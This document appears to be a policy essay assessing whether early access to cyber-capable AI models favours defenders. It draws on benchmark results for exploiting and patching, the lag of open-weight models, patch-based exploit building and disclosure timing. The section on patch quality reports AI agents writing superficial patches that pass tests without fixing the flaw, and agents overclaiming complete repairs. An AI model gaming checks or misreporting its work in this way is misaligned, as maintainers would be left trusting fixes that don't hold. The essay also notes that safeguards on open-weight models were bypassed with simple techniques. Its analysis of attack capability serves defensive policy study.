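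Defence looks well ahead in this test, but the result depends heavily on the software the model runs in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched 87.5% of the flaws and exploited 57.5% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the researchers' own simpler agent, the same model patched 60% and exploited 67.5%. Programming tools help with editing code, which is most of what patching involves. Codex refused some requests for safety reasons, which may have lowered its exploit scores.

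Results with newer models are less favorable to defenders. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave three agents the same 209 publicly known memory flaws, with the same crash reports for attack and defense. An "attack" only had to trigger the flaw, usually by causing a crash, which is much easier than taking over a machine.

| Test | Agent | Attack success | Repair success |
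|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, 40 flaws | Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Same | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Same | Researchers' agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60% |
| Heldt and colleagues, 209 flaws | OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% |
| Same | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% |
| Same | OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 96% | 85% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's small lead in repair could be chance. GPT-5.5, a later model that ran in the same tool, OpenCode, triggered 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. It triggered at least 23 flaws that it couldn't repair. If other upgrades follow this pattern, each new model will help attackers more than defenders, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

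Averages also hide weaknesses on particular types of flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered all 20 "use-after-free" flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11.

A model may have seen the fix for a public flaw during training, so Heldt and colleagues also built five test environments around flaws with no published fix, some of which were still unpatched in real software. Seven agents scored higher on average at repair in two environments and at attack in the other three. In two of those three, no agent scored anything for repair. Attack and repair earn partial credit under different rules, so the scores are better evidence of which side led than of how far it led. The researchers also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample.

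Scores varied as much between models as between environments. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.59 for attack. At least on these five environments, an attacker could have nearly matched one of Anthropic's best public models without using a restricted model.

Heldt and colleagues then let an attacking agent read each patch and try again, as anyone can with open-source software. Attackers won 115 of 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but they were also credited with a win if the patch stopped the program from building or working properly. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so the number of patches that attackers bypassed is unknown. The 524 checks made after a defender had stopped the original exploit are more useful. Another exploit still worked in 92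 of them (18%), though some of these checks were of unfinished patches.

### From a crash to a working exploit

Taking over the hospital's scanning machine is a serious attack, unlike the nuisance of making Quillpix crash. Two tests from 2026 measure how often models can go from causing a crash to taking control.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 real flaws, each with a description and an input that triggered it, and asked them to turn each flaw into an exploit that ran unauthorised code. With refusals switched off and a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. The software's standard protections were off in these tests, and turning them on lowered the success rates substantially. Academic researchers designed the test, but the paper's authors include employees of Anthropic,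 OpenAI and Google.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. All already had patches, and the standard protections were on, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that, with occasional human hints, Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41 and GPT-5.5 on two. The gap between the two models is far wider than in ExploitGym, so a claim that one model is "ahead" in security depends on the test. Both sets of results date from May, and newer models are probably better.

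The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says that some skeptics of the model's abilities had been describing an earlier version, and that tests of the April version, including the Institute's, changed the assessment of its abilities. The Institute also has models attack simulated networks, which may have no staff watching for intruders. Success there shows that a model can carry out the steps of an attack, but not that it would get past a hospital's security team.

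These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building exploits. They don't show whether it helps defenders, because none of these tests measures how well models fix vulnerabilities.

### Whether AI patches really work

Exploits are easier to grade than patches. An exploit either takes over the machine or fails, while a patch can stop the known crash without fixing the flaw, or fix the flaw but break something else.

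*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. It checked whether each patch stopped the original crash, whether it withstood many variations of the input that had caused the crash, and whether the patched program handled harmless inputs the same way as a correctly repaired version. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97% of the original crashes and withstood the variations in 82% of cases, but only 59% of its patches passed all three checks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 stopped 98% of the crashes and fully repaired 57% of the flaws. Every agent failed on the same 67 tasks, and raising the spending limit from $5 per task to as much as $25 barely helped.

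In one example, an AI agent's patch stopped a crash without fixing its cause. The compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, sometimes packed a function's inputs incorrectly, and another part of the program crashed when it read them. The developers corrected the packing. The agent instead added a check where the crash happened, so the inputs were still packed incorrectly and could cause the same problem elsewhere.

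The 59% probably understates how well these agents handle ordinary flaws, since the researchers chose ones where the right repair was far from the crash. But tests with old public flaws can make agents look better than they are. On one such test, Codex stopped 97% of the crashes, but 22% of its patches closely matched the developers' published ones, which suggests that the model had memorised them. For PatchBench, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised patch wouldn't fit.

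The AI Cyber Challenge had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report that, among patches that had passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% and 46% of those from two basic agents, which used models from early 2025, to be wrong. Two of the best competing systems did better, at 16% and 21%. One bad patch to an image library removed the flaw but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges.

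Tests that use only normal inputs can also pass a patch that doesn't fix the vulnerability. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an agent that added a length check and renamed some variables but left in place the call that let an attacker run commands. The patch passed because none of the tests included an attack. Asking the agent whether it has finished doesn't solve this. In a sample from the study by Heldt and colleagues, agents claimed 12 complete repairs of the unpublished flaws, but nine earned less than full marks.

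*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest results. Its test is closer to a defender's job because the agent has to find the flaws as well as fix them. The agent gets a program and a description of who might attack the program, but no hint about what is wrong or how many places need fixing. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67% of 250 tasks with planted flaws on a single attempt. It solved 79% at least once in four attempts, but that figure is less useful to a maintainer, who has to work out which of the four patches works.

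An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $1.85 on average, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 58% of the time at four cents an attempt. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for Quillpix, $1.85 pays for about one minute of a maintainer's time, which is too short to review a security patch. If a third of patches are wrong and the tests don't reveal which, free model usage saves the volunteers much less work than one would expect from the price.

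### People with and without AI

The agents in these tests mostly worked alone. A hospital's security staff would use a model alongside their own judgment. They might do better than the model by itself, for example by catching a bad patch, or worse, by spending hours investigating a convincing false alarm.

Morgan State University and Nemesys Insights don't appear to have published results from their two AI Safety Fund studies of people working with AI. There also seems to be no public randomized trial comparing defenders who use AI with defenders who don't.

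The closest studies are not controlled tests of attack and defense with the same models. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 software and IT workers played 40 rounds of an online game in which they defended a network against an automated attacker. Participants chose which version of the game to join, and the study did not compare people who had AI help with people who didn't. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used AI on practice break-ins. With one student and no comparison group, the study can't show how much the AI helped, and its exercises covered only attack.

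A useful trial could be small. Researchers could give 60 maintainers the same 20 vulnerability reports, some real and some false, and randomly choose half of the maintainers to use a restricted model. Comparing the two groups' correct decisions, working patches and hours spent would show whether the model helps with triage and review, where the shortage of people is worst.

### Which side the tests favor

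Neither attack nor defense had a consistent advantage in these tests. The programming agents in BountyBench did clearly better at defense. In Heldt and colleagues' tests, two of the three agents did better at attack on public flaws, and attack was also more successful in three of the five unpublished environments.

BountyBench's repair scores are probably too high, because the researchers checked each patch against one known exploit and a set of ordinary tests. In PatchBench, checking only whether a patch stopped the original crash inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. If the same correction applied to Codex's 90% repair score in BountyBench, its true repair rate would be about 49%, almost the same as its exploit rate. The vulnerabilities in PatchBench were unusually prone to bad repairs, so the right correction for BountyBench is likely smaller.

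Some attack scores are also too high. Heldt and colleagues counted a crash as a successful attack on the public flaws, but in ExploitGym the best model turned only about one crash in six into a working exploit, even with the standard protections off. GPT-5.5's 96% score therefore overstates how often it would achieve a complete break-in.

The tests also leave out much of the work of both attack and defence. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks skip important steps such as controlling a machine after breaking in and tracing a flaw to its root cause. More importantly, every test counts a patch as a success once it works and ignores the delay before users install it. Even a model that repaired flaws somewhat better than it exploited them could therefore put defenders at a disadvantage if both sides got it on the same day.

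## How long early access lasts and whom it favors

Developers offer early access to make up for the time users take to install patches. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it wanted its models "in the hands of trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers used AI at scale.

The argument for early access depends on four claims:

- Defenders get a capability before attackers do.
- Defenders use it to find the flaws that attackers would later find.
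- Maintainers fix those flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers catch up.
- Serious flaws become so scarce that attackers who catch up have little left to exploit.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the general case for "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), about a year before Glasswing. It proposed promoting wide access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default. Even at the strictest level, it proposed giving some defenders the capability so that they could prepare for attackers who would eventually get it too.

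### How far behind open-weight models are

A head start lasts until attackers can use a comparable model that nobody can monitor or switch off. The usual estimate of its length is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts that lag at four to seven months in mid-2026. It had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

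AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

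The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. It found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an older model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in overall ability.

Both tests predate any open-weight rival to Claude Mythos Preview, and the next two models had very different results on ExploitBench. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 failed to gain full control on any of the benchmark's 41 browser flaws, while the leading American models did so on 20 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*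 that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones, so its warning deserves some suspicion. Epoch AI's broader index gives a less dramatic result, placing GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore nearly match Mythos at building browser exploits but be weaker overall.

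| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Same | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
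| Anthropic's exploit tests (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 months |

A defender's head start also depends on when it got access. Z.ai said on 14 August that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai released the weights on schedule, Glasswing's launch partners had 143 days from the April announcement, plus the weeks many had already spent using Mythos Preview. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, had 87 days. OpenAI promised its $1 billion on 3 September, after the weights were due. Its recipients can get a head start with newer models, but by the time they begin, attackers may already have a model with capabilities close to those of Mythos Preview.

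### Why a lag in capability is only a stand-in

The important date for the hospital is when somebody uses a capable model against it, which could be before or after the release of a comparable open-weight model. It could come earlier because a government may have a strong model of its own, and a criminal may get past the safeguards on a public closed model or steal a vetted user's account. It could come later because GLM-5.3 needs a great deal of computing power to run well, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, and a gang needs time to learn how to use it.

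Attackers may also care more about privacy than about the most skilled model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds back most cybercrime. He thinks criminals would gain from help with many ordinary tasks, such as breaking in, spreading through a network and writing malware, on a machine where no AI developer can watch or ban them. If he is right, much of defenders' head start ended with GLM-5.2 in June, although that model was much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

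Refusals won't delay attackers much once they have the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Cost isn't much of a barrier to using open-weight models either. According to AISI, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, though the cheapest model also made the least progress.

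### A browser and a water pump

For any one machine, defenders neutralise a flaw in time if:

*days to find + check + patch + install < days of head start*

A head start of four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. The table compares a browser that updates itself within days with a control system that a utility can patch only during a yearly shutdown. The times are invented, except for the two weeks to patch the browser, which is the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws that maintainers had fixed.

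| | Browser | Utility's control system |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 7 days | 7 days |
| Check | 7 days | 14 days |
| Patch | 14 days | 60 days |
| Release and install | 14 days | 0 to 365 days, depending on the next shutdown |
| Total | 42 days | 81 to 446 days |
| Result with 120 days | 78 days to spare | In time if the shutdown comes within 39 days of the patch |
| Result with 210 days | 168 days to spare | In time if the shutdown comes within 129 days of the patch |

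If utilities' shutdowns are spread evenly through the year, 11% of utilities install the patch in time with the shorter head start and 35% with the longer one. An 87-day head start, like the one Glasswing's June members had, leaves six days between the patch and the deadline, so fewer than 2% install it in time.

Even if a perfect model found, checked and patched the flaw instantly, only 33% to 58% of utilities would install the patch in time, because the rest would still be waiting for a shutdown. A second shutdown each year, with no improvement in the model, would raise the original figures to 21% and 71%. With a seven-month head start, the extra shutdown would therefore help more utilities than the perfect model would (71% versus 58%).

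The example is simplified, but infrequent patching is a real problem for this kind of equipment. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap offensive AI will hit industrial systems and connected devices hardest, because their owners often go long periods without patching and don't know everything they have. A utility that can't stop its pumps can still disconnect the vulnerable controller from outside networks or filter what reaches it. It can do this within days, but only after somebody tells it about the flaw.

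Even the browser's fix can arrive after the head start ends if the flaw waits too long to be checked. With a 120-day head start, if Claude finds a flaw on day seven but nobody checks it until day 100, the fix won't reach users until about day 135. Thousands of Anthropic's open-source findings have waited longer than that.

### Patches reveal flaws to attackers

The formula covers only attackers who find a flaw with a comparable model. Attackers can also learn of a flaw from its patch, and the head start on that flaw then ends as soon as the patch becomes visible.

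Building an exploit from a patch used to require scarce experts. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working exploits on its own from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also used 21 Windows kernel patches to build eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code. Keeping source code secret therefore gives limited protection once a patched version is out.

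Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox's security fixes into working exploits before users could update. Firefox's developers add these fixes to the public code before releasing them. Researchers gave the model a Firefox version and the public code changes made since, and asked it to attack that version. It succeeded against all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If a user visited a web page containing the exploit, it could read any file on their computer. Each exploit took the model 12 to 48 hours, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports.

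A second condition is that users must install a fix before an attacker can build an exploit from it, which may take two days or less once the fix is public. The imaginary browser met the first condition with 78 days to spare, but it fails this one because its users receive the update up to 14 days after the fix is written.

The same method failed on Chrome after Epoch had spent about $100,000, so the danger varies even between browsers with large security teams. Epoch advises developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly. Keeping the reports private helps less if a model can reconstruct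 the flaw from the code.

Patches help some people more than others, because once a patch is released, anybody with an open-weight model and a modest budget can try to work out the flaw from it. Someone whose browser updates itself is exposed for a few days. A utility that can't install the patch until its next shutdown, six months away, may be in more danger during that time than if nobody had found the flaw. If attackers had a 20% chance of discovering the flaw within a year without a patch, their chance over those six months would be about 11%. Withholding patches would still be worse for most people, since the flaw would remain and somebody would eventually find it.

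Early access therefore favors organisations that update quickly and can temporarily harm those that don't. A program that speeds up vulnerability discovery without also helping slower organisations update will widen the gap between the two groups.

### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often a second party finds the same flaw.

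*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 exploits for flaws that were secret when the exploits' owners acquired them. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws. The exploits and their flaws lasted almost seven years on average before public disclosure.

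Part of the difference comes from the software studied. Researchers search popular browsers constantly, often with similar tools and for rewards, so they tend to report the same bugs. The private exploits covered a wider range of products, and their builders presumably preferred flaws that others would miss. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't count flaws that other governments or criminal groups found and kept secret, so the overall rediscovery rate is probably higher than 5.7%. Neither study measures the chance that an attacker will find a flaw, since many rediscoveries are by other defenders.

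A higher rate makes fixing a flaw more valuable but leaves less time to do it. The table shows how many of 1,000 secret flaws someone else would find if the daily chance of discovery stayed constant. The first two rates come from the 2017 studies, and the third is a hypothetical one to show what might happen if everyone searched with similar models.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Found by others in 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
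|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 5 | 14 | 57 |
| 20% | 18 | 54 | 200 |
| 80% | 124 | 328 | 800 |

If others rediscover 5.7% of flaws within a year, at least 943 of 1,000 repairs make no difference to attackers that year, but maintainers can take 90 days on each with little risk. At 80%, most of the repairs matter, and a third of the flaws are no longer secret after 90 days. This is why Anthropic sets shorter disclosure deadlines. It also means that defenders' head start on a particular flaw can be much shorter than the lag between models.

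Epoch's Firefox test suggests that the rate could be high when people use the same model. The public fixes alone weren't enough to escape Firefox's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. For each release, GLM-5.3 also had to find an unpublished flaw, and it apparently found the same one every time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. A defender who had run GLM-5.3 on Firefox a month earlier would probably have found that flaw too.

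But the result also shows that defenders' early searches with a strong model don't find everything that an attacker's model will find later. Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview since the spring, and an open-weight model still found a way out of the sandbox in the autumn. Mozilla may have introduced the flaw after its first search, or Mythos may have missed it.

### Whether serious flaws run out

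Security researcher Dan Geer proposed in 2014 that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market at ten times the going price and publish them all. He argued that this would work only if flaws are sparse. If Quillpix's volunteers fix five serious flaws, they remove half of an attacker's options when it contains ten, but almost none when it contains 10,000. Schneier also discussed how common flaws are in an essay that year about whether governments should fix or exploit the flaws they find.

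Rediscovery rates can be used to estimate how many flaws a program has. Suppose two independent searches of Quillpix each find 20 flaws. If ten appear in both lists, each search has found about half of the flaws, and the total is around 40. If only one appears in both, the total is around 400. Two searches with the same model aren't fully independent, because both will miss the same difficult flaws, so this method can underestimate the total.

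Recent searches suggest that flaws were fairly dense, at least in large programs. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in one popular operating system kernel. Epoch AI counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The increase is good evidence that more flaws are being discovered, but it can't show how many remain. A more informative measure would be whether repeated searches of the same unchanged code find fewer serious flaws each time.

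When software has many flaws, early repairs do little because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. Suppose a kernel has 400 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each. The attacker has a 98% chance of finding at least one. If defenders fix half, the chance is still 87%. It falls to 33% when 40 flaws remain and to 4% when four remain. Most of the benefit comes near the end, so a program that stops halfway may have paid for many repairs without making the kernel much safer.

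Mozilla, which has done this work, takes the most optimistic view. *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert effort on one bug that machines couldn't find, and that this advantage disappears if machines can find all such bugs cheaply. Mozilla said it had found no category of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. But Firefox's developers had already fixed 22 flaws found by Opus 4.6 before Mythos led them to 271 more, so a better model may still find many flaws after another model has searched.

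### What happens as both sides search more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models software vulnerabilities and finds that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In a simple version of the argument, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share independently. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that defenders have not fixed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use nine. At 50% they can use 25, because they find many more flaws and defenders still miss half of those. At 90% the number drops back to nine, because defenders have found most of what attackers find.

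The later improvement depends on defenders fixing what they find. By November 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source findings Anthropic had reported to them. The last column shows the outcome at that rate.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix everything they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
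| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

Better models eventually make the program safer if defenders fix every flaw they find, but keep making it more dangerous if defenders fix only a few. A head start for defenders doesn't change this much. For example, if the program has 100 flaws and defenders can find 90% of them while attackers can still find only 50%, attackers have five usable flaws when defenders fix everything they find and 44 when they fix one in eight.

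The one-in-eight rate comes from a single company's reports to open-source projects, many of them recent, and it may rise. Defenders would also do better than the table suggests if they and attackers tend to find the same flaws. Still, the current rate is a strong reason to spend additional money on repair and installation rather than more discovery, at least for projects like Quillpix. The developer jyn likewise wrote in *a year to fix security*, a September blog post published after the release of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, that the "hard remaining part is deploying the fixes."

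### Leaks of restricted models and their results

The head start can also end early if a restricted model leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks the weights were online. Companies guard models like Mythos much more closely, and vetted users normally reach them over the internet without receiving a copy. But Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that the launch of Glasswing significantly increased the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at the company.

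Rivals may be able to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. He hasn't proved this publicly, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that it would fit Kimi's results. Kimi was much weaker at exploits than at general tasks, and Anthropic blocks advanced attack requests on its public models, so Moonshot would have had few answers of that kind to copy.

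If this explanation is right, blocking such requests on public models lengthens the head start even when a few attackers get past the blocks. By the same reasoning, a stolen vetted account is more dangerous, because a thief who used a Red-tier account undetected for months could collect the answers that the public model refuses to give.

Stored findings can leak as well. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Such a leak happened in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. In May, 59 days after the patch, criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals that hadn't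 installed the update.

Prompt disclosure limits this risk, because a stolen list of flaws loses its value as users install the fixes. Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws increases it, because each flaw adds to what a thief could gain and the maintainer who could fix it doesn't know it exists.

### New code and stolen passwords

Programmers add new flaws while defenders remove old ones. If Quillpix has 200 flaws, and its volunteers fix 50 a year while new code adds 50, the total never falls. AI tools could easily add more flaws by helping people write code faster than anybody can review it. The same tools can also check each change before release, and Google's Big Sleep caught a flaw in SQLite this way. Early access could be especially useful at this stage, because a fix takes little work and no user has to install it. But a developer has to run the check on every change,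 and volunteers may not have the money for that once their credits expire.

Many break-ins don't need a software flaw. A criminal with a hospital administrator's password can log in normally, even if Quillpix is perfectly patched. Early access to a bug-finding model does little to prevent this, though a model may be able to spot suspicious logins or accounts with more permissions than they need. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular updates, strong access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. These measures were good advice long before Mythos, and organisations can adopt them without anyone's approval.

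### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was due to end the next day.

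The letter asks every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as an emergency, and to use other protections where it can't patch without interrupting essential services. It asks governments to fund defense, share information about threats and speed up trusted-access programs. It asks AI companies to provide "significant funding", training and hands-on support as well as models. It sets no funding amounts or deadlines, and includes no way to check whether a signatory has done what the letter asks. OpenAI made its $1 billion commitment a week after the letter, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

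Many signatories would profit if readers followed this advice. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models, security vendors sell products built around them, and public money for defensive AI would probably reach both groups. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) also lists banks and insurers among the signatories. Their interest is different because they lose money when attacks succeed, though they might still prefer that governments pay for the protection.

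The letter doesn't cite evidence that the window is narrowing. The best support for that claim comes from AISI, which doesn't sell models and measured a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models than in 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's range. Across all abilities, Epoch put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Defenders have less time left before attackers match any given model, but it isn't clear that open-weight developers are catching up faster.

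### What would still help against much stronger models

Early access to a frontier model gives defenders lasting protection only if they keep finding and repairing flaws as new models appear, or if the supply of flaws eventually runs out. Suppose a closed model in January can find flaws that earlier models missed, and an open-weight model matches it in June. Defenders who searched their code with the January model are better prepared for the open-weight model, but by June another closed model may be able to find flaws that both missed.

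Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, described two possibilities to Platformer in April. In the optimistic case, models are one step past human ability, and there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" to fix. In the pessimistic case, every new model will reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. Even in the optimistic case, he thought defenders would have limited time, because he expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

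Fixing a bug protects against a stronger attacker only if that attacker would have used that bug. Broader changes, such as rewriting Quillpix's caption reader in a memory-safe language or closing off exposed code as OpenSSH did, should last longer, although a better model may still find a logical mistake in the new code. Mozilla cautions that Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents only certain classes of flaw, and says the company can't stop all its other work to rewrite decades of older code.

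Limiting the damage from a break-in also helps against unknown flaws. The hospital can keep its scanners on a separate network and give each account only the permissions it needs, so an attacker who gets in through Quillpix can't reach the patient records directly. A much stronger model might find a way across, or persuade a staff member to provide one. The water utility has a sturdier option, a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure whatever the control software does. The utility can fit one without early access to any model.
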